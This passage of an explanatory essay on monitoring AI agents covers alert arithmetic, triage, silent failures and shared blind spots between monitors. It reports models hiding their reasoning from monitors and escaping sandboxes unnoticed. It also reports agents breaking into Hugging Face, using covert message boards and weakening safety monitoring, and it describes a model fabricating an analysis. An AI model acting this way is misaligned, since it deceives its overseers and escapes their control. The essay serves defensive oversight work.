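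Reading whole sessions takes more computation. If the monitor rereads the entire record after each of 100 equal steps, it reads about 50 times as much text as it would by reading the record once at the end. Checking every tenth step reduces that to 5.5 times, but lets the agent take up to nine steps unobserved. The monitor may also lose track of an early instruction in a long session, as agents do.

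To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, though OpenAI gave no numbers. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity, which seems generous for one of the misses. After some commands got stuck, the model tried to stop every process on the machine that it had permission to stop. This did no harm, but only because the command timed out. The US military's 1980 standard for failure analysis rated a failure by its worst possible outcome, so this one might have scored higher under that standard.

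OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks that followed.

### Nine true alerts among a thousand

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

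true alerts = 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of alerts that are true = 9 ÷ 1,009 ≈ 0.9%

A reviewer would see about 111 false alarms for each real one. At five minutes each, the day's alerts would take 84 hours to review, which is a full day's work for more than ten people. Those people would probably get worse at reviewing as the day went on, like the testers who approved more and more of Claude Code's dangerous commands.

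Catching the tenth harmful action would hardly change the ratio of true to false alerts, but cutting the false alarm rate to 0.001% would leave only 10 false alarms a day. One way to get there is to run a second, slower check on everything the first one flags. If it kept 90% of the true alerts and dismissed 99% of the false ones, reviewers would see about eight true alerts and ten false ones a day. The two checks need to make different mistakes, because a second check that makes the same mistakes as the first will confirm its false alarms.

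Judging whole sessions may help too, but only if the monitor uses the extra context well. Suppose the million actions make up 5,000 sessions of 200 actions each. If the monitor flagged every session that contained a suspicious action, about 18% of harmless sessions would include at least one false alarm, and reviewers would still get around 900 harmless sessions a day. Whole-session judging reduces false alarms when the rest of the session explains the action, for example when the user asked for that exact deletion ten steps earlier.

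OpenAI's monitor raised 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of sessions, or at most one per 20,000 sessions, so false alarms at that level must be rare. The figure doesn't show how many harmful sessions the monitor missed, because a monitor that hardly ever flags anything also raises few false alarms.

The storage agent is easier to monitor. It makes about 7,300 deletions a year, and if one in 1,000 is wrong, the same monitor would raise about seven true alerts and seven false ones. Someone could easily review an alert every few weeks.

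### Triage by severity

Alerts can be worth reviewing even when few of them are true. If a review costs $10 and losing the ledger would cost $1 million, the review is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing that loss. For an alert about a $50 test volume, the chance would have to be more than 1 in 5. Reviewers' time is limited, so they should review alerts about possible disasters first.

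Boston and colleagues apply this idea by adapting FMEA, a 1949 method for listing possible failures. They assign each finding one of four levels of seriousness. A finding at the highest level stops automated processing, and one at the second level requires a person to review the result before anyone relies on it. People only occasionally sample findings at the third level, and software handles those at the lowest.

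The test used an unfinished AI system for auditing company accounts, which processed 120 sets of invented documents in 220 runs. The monitors produced 10,453 findings. Sorting them by severity reduced the number sent to people 43-fold, to 243.

But 220 of those 243 came from a flaw in the test. The simulator had counted hidden files created by the Mac operating system, so its expected count for each set was 20 documents instead of 10. The other 23 findings concerned the audit system.

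The researchers had also planted one error in each of 100 sets of documents, and the monitors could not tell these sets from the clean ones. The audit system was treating every document as an invoice, which produced about 46 findings per run whether or not the accounts were wrong. So the experiment shows that triage can reduce the amount of reading, but not that it keeps the findings that matter. Boston and colleagues sensibly recommend repairing this kind of basic fault first, because nobody will see the subtler errors until then.

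Simple grouping would have achieved most of the reduction. One monitor produced 10,057 of the findings, all from the invoice fault, and another produced the 220 from the hidden files. Treating each of these as a single problem would have left 178 items, even without severity levels.

The test used severity alone, although the full method also considers how likely a failure is and how much it affects. Most monitors in the test had a fixed severity level, so if someone sets a monitor's level too low, people may never look at anything it finds. The storage company could base the level on which volume an action affects rather than on the type of action, so that any deletion involving finance data goes to a person.

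### When models stop writing down their reasoning

Many transcript monitors rely on an agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Irving and colleagues, 2025) argued that this text gives people a rare chance to catch an intention to misbehave. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, wrote that it was avoiding a scanner. But the paper's subtitle called the opportunity "fragile", and by late 2026 it had begun to shrink.

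In May, UK AISI warned in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 interviews with experts, that oversight could become harder. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that, in the institute's tests of new models, many of the properties monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than expected. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

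Models can now do more without writing out their reasoning. With no written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier had managed only problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

Models have also become better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study from earlier in 2026 in which 13 models followed such instructions in at most about 15% of cases. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra did so in 60.9% of cases on reasoning of moderate length, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, two earlier OpenAI models. Models still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests measure what models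 can do when instructed, and AISI has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use.

AISI then tested a monitor that had access only to the models' actions, by telling models to escape from simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. A newer model, which AISI calls Derwent without naming its developer, escaped unnoticed in 32% of attempts.

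The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated series of actions. This is a good reason to combine monitoring with hardening, because a stronger sandbox forces an agent to take more steps, and each step gives the monitor another chance to detect the escape. A monitor is weakest when one short command can do the damage, as happened at PocketOS.

Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect the trend to continue. They found at OpenAI that models that predict text better can also reason better without writing, and that later stages of training can increase a model's control over what it writes. These abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but developers can't easily avoid them because they come from the same work that makes models more capable.

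Written reasoning is still somewhat useful for monitoring. According to 凤凰网, when OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own records or weaken the monitoring of internal work, their reasoning showed it. The outside evaluator METR found no evidence that a model had successfully falsified its reasoning. AISI also considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

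When an agent doesn't write down its reasoning, the main effect on ordinary mistakes is that they are harder to diagnose. The storage agent has no reason to hide its deletion of the ledger. But if it decides without writing anything, the fourth row of its trace will be empty, and the engineer will have to find the cause by replaying the decision with and without the outdated note. The success codes, the keys and the state of the volume will still be there. A monitor that compares deletions with the ownership register will work as well as before, since it never used the reasoning.

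Companies that rely on written reasoning to monitor a model may find it hard to tell whether a new model behaves better or reveals less in its reasoning. Financial Express reports that Astra produced about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may well have behaved better, but it also writes less when told that someone is monitoring it, and in some successful simulated attacks it wrote no reasoning. If the flags depended on written reasoning, some of the difference could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

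OpenAI is studying alternatives, including monitors that read a model's internal activity directly. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish a few measurements of how well people can still follow their models' reasoning. Before switching models, a company could then check whether the new model's reasoning is likely to be harder to monitor.

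## 2025 to 2026: Checking that the monitors work

A monitor can stop working without anyone noticing, as FirstEnergy's alarms did in 2003. A failure is silent when its signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent failures over eight weeks in spring 2026 in a personal assistant that an independent researcher runs on a single Mac. This is the most detailed record of silent failures in an AI agent system.

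### Twenty-two silent failures

The assistant has about 40 scheduled jobs, such as gathering research papers, keeping notes and sending summaries by chat message. By June, it had 4,286 tests for its code and another 827 checks for things like its settings. Wu counted an incident only if every automated indicator stayed green while the system was failing. These silent failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. People discovered about 70% of them by noticing something odd in the assistant's output, such as a summary that looked shallow or hadn't arrived.

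Wu sorted the incidents by how each error escaped notice:

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the machine | 1, plus parts of others | A monitoring script crashed on a malformed character and stayed dead for seven days |
| Wrong assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all of them wrong, and ran without it for five days |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | An alert said only "Bad Gateway" when a model provider's free quota had run out |
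| Fabrication | 4 | A model turned error messages into a news analysis |
| Skipped steps and blind instruments | 8 | A finished, tested daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

How long a failure went unnoticed had little to do with how complicated the code was. The failures that went unnoticed longest came from places that no test covered, such as differences between the list of jobs and what the scheduler would actually run.

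### A crisis that never happened

Only systems that write text can produce failures in the fabrication class. Wu calls such output "fail-plausible", meaning that the system turns an internal error into fluent, believable but false text.

In one case, a nightly job used a model to look for connections among about 290 notes. A malformed character cut off a request to the model, and the reply was an error message. The program printed error messages in the same place as results, so lines like "HTTP Error 400" accumulated where the findings should have been. The job then asked the model to find themes in this material. The model wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site where people share AI models and data), and the assistant sent it out as that night's insight. The most important repair was a three-character change that sent the error messages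 somewhere else.

If the storage-cleaning agent's list of deletions failed to load, a model asked to summarise the night might invent a report that 20 routine deletions had gone smoothly. A reader would have a better chance of noticing the failure if the summary were missing.

### Sixty-seven checks that checked nothing

Of Wu's 827 checks, 67 did nothing. The program that ran them looked for each check's code under one name, but these 67 stored it under another, so for each one the program ran an empty piece of code, which can't fail, and reported a pass. This went on for months, until Wu added a new check, broke something on purpose to make it fail, and saw it pass.

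Wu also reviewed 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place beforehand could have prevented them, and whether the checks added afterwards would stop a repeat. The earlier checks would have prevented none of the 15, but the later ones would wholly or largely block 13 (87%) from recurring. In 12 cases, the cause was something nobody had thought to check.

A score near zero was almost guaranteed because the study included only incidents that the automated indicators had missed. It doesn't count the faults that the checks did stop, so the zero makes them look worse than they are. The finding about repairs is more useful. Wu fixed a missing line of code in one place, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same fault in eight others. Where Wu turned lessons into automatic scans of all the code, the faults had not come back by the end of the study, although some of those scans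 were only a few weeks old.

All this evidence comes from one system with one human operator. That operator and an AI assistant, Claude, built the system, wrote the incident reports and sorted them into classes, and Claude drafted the paper. Nobody independent checked the sorting. Failures that were still undetected in June are missing. The 70% figure may also not apply to other systems, because Wu reads the output unusually carefully.

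### An automatic reader

If a person reading the output was the best detector, the obvious next step is to automate the reading. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) reports an attempt from that summer. Five fixed rules look for traces of past fabrications, such as error codes in a summary. A language model then reads any text that a rule flags. The model must quote its evidence word for word, and the program discards any quotation that isn't in the text.

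In a test of the fixed rules alone, the observer caught all six fabrications of known kinds and flagged none of four sound texts, but it missed all four fabrications of new kinds. The language model might do better on those, but it normally receives only what the rules have flagged, so they would never reach it. Most silent failures also leave no text that an observer of this type could examine, as was the case for 16 of 24 incidents that Wu labelled.

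The observer flagged nothing in 12 days of live use. The paper reports the observer's live accuracy as undefined rather than perfect, because Wu had written down before the trial began that a quiet period would not count as success. More companies should write down in advance how they will judge monitors they have built and want to keep.

The observer also had ten silent failures. It once read only the first 2,000 characters of a healthy report and described it as cut off. The setting meant to enable its alerts wasn't connected to anything. When the language model was 90% confident that a text was fine, the program displayed 90% confidence that the text was fabricated. People found nearly all of these failures by auditing the code or reading the observer's reports sceptically.

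### Breaking something to see the alarm fire

Wu's main remedy is to create the condition an alarm should detect, confirm that the alarm fires, and then undo the change. Wu calls this sabotage validation. It resembles Netflix's deliberate failures, but it tests the safeguard instead of the service.

A test of an alert has to cause the real condition that the alert is meant to detect. One of Wu's critical alerts was meant to detect a total loss of the language models. It searched a log for a phrase that the monitored program had never written. The alert's test still passed, because the test supplied the phrase itself.

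When safeguards run in series, one can also hide whether the next one works. Suppose that a program blocks the storage agent from deleting any volume with a registered owner, and that an alarm goes off if such a deletion happens anyway. An engineer who tries to delete a dummy volume will see the block work but learn nothing about the alarm. To test the alarm, the engineer has to switch off the block for that one volume. Wu does something similar by disabling one detector at a time and checking that the old fabrication it was built to catch now gets through. If it doesn't, another rule is catching it.

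How often to test depends on how long the company can afford to have a dead alarm. If an alarm breaks at a random moment, then on average it has been broken for half the time between tests when someone finds out:

share of time without a working alarm ≈ breakdowns per year × half the interval between tests, in years

An alarm that breaks once a year is broken about 1% of the time with weekly tests and about 4% with monthly ones. Without tests, it stays broken until someone notices that it failed to report an accident.

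### An alert needs its own way out

Wu's assistant once lost its gateway, the program that sends and receives all its messages, for nine hours. (Wu gives 13 hours as the minimum silence and doesn't explain the discrepancy.) Three alarms should have reported the failure. A filter for quiet hours held back the first, even on the channel meant for emergencies. The second wrote a warning in a log but sent no notification. The third was a restart script that reported success without checking whether the gateway had come back.

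Afterwards, Wu made it a rule that an alert must travel by a path that the failing system can't take down. If the gateway sends the messages, something else has to report that the gateway is down. This is easy to get wrong in a large company, where monitoring, chat and staff logins may all depend on the same cloud region. The storage company could run a small program at a different provider that telephones the engineer on duty whenever an alert arrives or a heartbeat fails to arrive.

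Wu's observer doesn't meet this standard. It runs on the same Mac as everything it watches, and it lost a day of its trial when the Mac was switched off.

### "Nothing found" or "not allowed to look"

The 60-day silence came from a repeatedly failing backup to an external disk. Wu tested six explanations over several weeks, and all were wrong. The operating system had been blocking scheduled jobs from accessing the disk. It had also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that Wu's system recorded as normal.

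An empty result can mean that a tool searched and found nothing, or that it couldn't search. Wu's tools now record a refusal as a separate finding. Later audits found the same flaw elsewhere in the system. A program that checked a log for tampering reported no problems after someone had deleted the whole log. A scan for leaked passwords gave the same result when it failed to run as when it found none. Wu found these flaws by asking what each check would report if the thing it verified had already failed, which is a good question to ask of any safeguard.

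Suppose the program that looks up a volume's owner loses its permission to read the register. If it treats an empty answer as "no owner", it will approve every deletion by the storage agent, and the ledger could be lost. The program should have three possible answers (an owner, no owner, and unable to check) and block the deletion on the last one. The nightly report should also state how much it covered, for example "checked 20 of 20 deletions and flagged none" rather than "no problems found".

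### Two monitors that share a blind spot

A second monitor seems like good insurance against all this. If two monitors each miss 1 harmful action in 100, and their misses are independent, then both miss:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Now suppose that a tenth of each monitor's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a log that neither can read. The chance that both miss has two parts, one for the shared cause and one for coincidence:

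(0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.00108, or about 1 in 930

That is more than ten times worse, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. It also means that further monitors hardly help:

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two monitors both miss | Three monitors all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 930 | 1 in 1,000 |
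| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

Measuring what share of the monitors' misses have a common cause requires a large test. A company could plant 1,000 harmful actions and compare which ones each monitor missed. If the monitors were independent, the chance of them missing two or more of the same actions would be only about 1 in 200. But even if a tenth of the misses shared a cause, the expected overlap would be only about one action, so a convincing test would need several thousand planted actions.

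The same reasoning applies when a language model monitors an agent that runs on a similar model. The storage agent makes about seven wrong deletions a year, so a monitor that misses 1 in 100 would let one through about every 14 years. But if a tenth of the agent's mistakes come from a misreading that the monitor shares, such as trusting an old label, the monitor would miss all of those, and a wrong deletion would get through about every 15 months. Wu also cites research showing that language models recognise their own writing and rate it more favourably.

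Using another developer's model should reduce the overlap but probably won't eliminate it, since developers train on much of the same text. It is better to pair a language model with a program that compares each deletion with the ownership register. The program will also make mistakes, but they won't come from how it interprets the label.

### Signs seen in May and understood in July

An alarm can work perfectly and still achieve nothing if the people who receive it don't act. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a test of their hacking skills broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, the site from Wu's imaginary crisis. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that came with it include a record of what staff saw, and when:

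| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who ran the response in July didn't know about the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
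| July 5 | An internal service had gone down, and responders found that an intruder had administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool raised another alert | Staff began stopping the tests that day and made the connection on July 20 |

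The break-in at Hugging Face took place between July 11 and 13, two weeks after the alert of June 27. OpenAI reports that the responders in June had also come across the message board. So at least two groups of staff knew about it before July 5, and the people in charge still didn't see what it meant. A security team could reasonably treat a security alert set off by a hacking test as an expected result of the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed the signs or failed to act on them; it did both, and the two failures need different fixes.

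The monitors that read OpenAI's agents' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI believes its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company had improved the monitor on exactly this type of behaviour after the fact. Wu's observer also did very well on incidents that had already happened. Someone would still have had to act on the page, and in June someone looked into an alert and let the test continue.

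OpenAI's most useful change may therefore be to require responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Someone now has to justify continuing rather than stopping, and the agents are switched off if responders are still unsure when the time runs out. OpenAI is also specifying who may stop a run and who may approve a restart, and it is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

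In October 2026, OpenAI reported two further cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. A regular test alarm would help here too, because it would fail to arrive if the monitor had been switched off, no matter who or what had done it.

### Dismissed flags and spoiled evidence

Anthropic trains its models on large numbers of practice tasks that software scores automatically. Some of these tasks are faulty and reward cheating. Automated monitors flag them, and a human decides what to do. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so the faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing new tasks faster than it could vet them. It then froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of its tasks for various problems.

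A wrongly dismissed flag looks the same in the records as a rightly dismissed one. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissal. It would also help to send a random sample of dismissed flags to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first reviewer's decision. Even if the second reviewer finds no mistakes in a sample of 50, the true share of wrong dismissals could be as high as 6%.

Anthropic also discovered that several misconfigurations had caused it to train on its models' written reasoning in a fraction of runs. This is a serious problem because many transcript monitors rely on that reasoning. If training scores the reasoning as well as the result, a model can learn to write whatever scores well and hide the rest. The monitor would then be reading less truthful text, and its output would not show the change.

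*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, sets out the possible consequences of training against a model's chain of thought (CoT). Anthropic might overlook misbehaviour or mistake it for an accident, and later models could inherit the habit if they learn from earlier models' reasoning. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report didn't rely much on reading the reasoning, so Redwood doesn't take the error as typical of the company's safety work. OpenAI made the same kind of mistake and found no clear loss in how well it could monitor its models, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

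Both companies had also monitored their own coding agents closely but their tests much less. Anthropic mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of test transcripts after the fact. Yet the models had the fewest safeguards and the strongest reasons to look for a way around an obstacle during tests.

### Everybody's responsibility

In OpenAI's case, several groups each saw part of the problem. Something similar happens in teams made up entirely of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent and a team of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers, to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the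 agents had to choose between the two targets.

With Claude Mythos Preview, programs written by teams of agents detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for two more. It doesn't simply grow with ability, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model on one of the other tasks. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole. When they saw a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's responsibility.

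Some obvious remedies didn't reliably work. The researchers tried a group chat and had the programmers review each other's code, with and without instructions to look for safety problems. They also told each programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. They got the best results by naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

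The set-up forces a choice that real projects can sometimes avoid, and a team that put cost first was following one of its instructions. All the models came from Anthropic. Even so, the result matches much experience with human organisations and is easy to apply. Each row of the storage company's risk inventory has an owner, but nobody is responsible for checking whether the rows work together. One person should have that responsibility and the authority to stop the agent.

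### Where the chain of watchers can end

Adding a monitor to watch each monitor doesn't solve the problem of monitors failing, because each new one can also break, as Wu's observer did ten times. A third monitor also adds almost nothing if it shares a cause of failure with the first two. Wu's rule is to try to retire an old mechanism before adding a new one.

A better place to stop is a test alarm that a particular person is expecting. Suppose the storage company stages a forbidden deletion of a dummy volume every Monday at ten, and the head of storage should get an alert on her phone within five minutes. If any part of the chain between the volume and her phone has broken, no alert will arrive, so this one test covers the whole chain. Her task is also much easier than that of the people in Mackworth's clock experiment, because she knows when to expect the alert.

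She may go on holiday, or stop paying attention to the Monday alerts after a year. So the company could make the agent's permission to delete expire after eight days unless she confirms the alert. If the monitoring fails and nobody notices, the agent stops deleting and the company pays slightly more for storage. This only suits systems that can stop safely. The test covers only one kind of wrong deletion, so the company still needs its 120 days to recover from the others. Wu sets aside half an hour a week to read the assistant's output as an ordinary user would, with no coding allowed. In the first months, he kept finding faults this way that the automated checks had missed.

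### What outsiders add

People inside a company share its assumptions and deadlines, so their checks can fail for the same reasons. Outside reviewers can help if they get enough access. For the July incident, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Redwood Research adds that the reviewers edited the report after comments from the company, and that checking OpenAI's own account was outside their task.

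Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI set the terms of the review and limited it to roughly the week of the break-in. Other researchers later found that OpenAI agents had also used a German wiki as a message board. Its moderators had been deleting the agents' pages in June. The researchers think OpenAI staff probably found out and shut the agents down, because the activity stopped abruptly after visits linked to the company. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the agents' use of the wiki, and the reviewers could hardly have found it within the limits they were given, even though the wiki was public.

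Outside review can also work before publication. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI sent Redwood a draft of its report on accidentally training on reasoning, then changed it in response to the most important criticisms. Redwood argues that companies should make it a policy to get outside feedback on whether their evidence supports their claims about risk.

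Incident reports have the best record of the three kinds of outside help. OpenAI connected its July 19 alert to the break-in partly because Hugging Face had published an account of the break-in and the two companies could compare the stolen credentials. OpenAI's announcement then prompted the search that uncovered the break-ins by Anthropic's models. Wu suggests that every report on an AI agent should state how long the failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. Few reports do this, and without those two facts other companies can't tell which of their own monitors to distrust.

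Regulators can require such reports and set limits that a company may not relax when it falls behind schedule. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test that directly, since one aircraft would have to fly for 114,000 years. Manufacturers have to rely on calculations about parts and backups, which can be badly wrong about failures that share a cause, as with the aircraft battery of 2013. For AI agents, a regulator could begin with facts that are easier to check, such as the date of the last full alarm test and the name of the person who can stop the system.

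Reporting rules also have to cover the systems that cause harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's rules may not apply to the model that did most of the damage in July, which OpenAI built for internal research and never meant to release.
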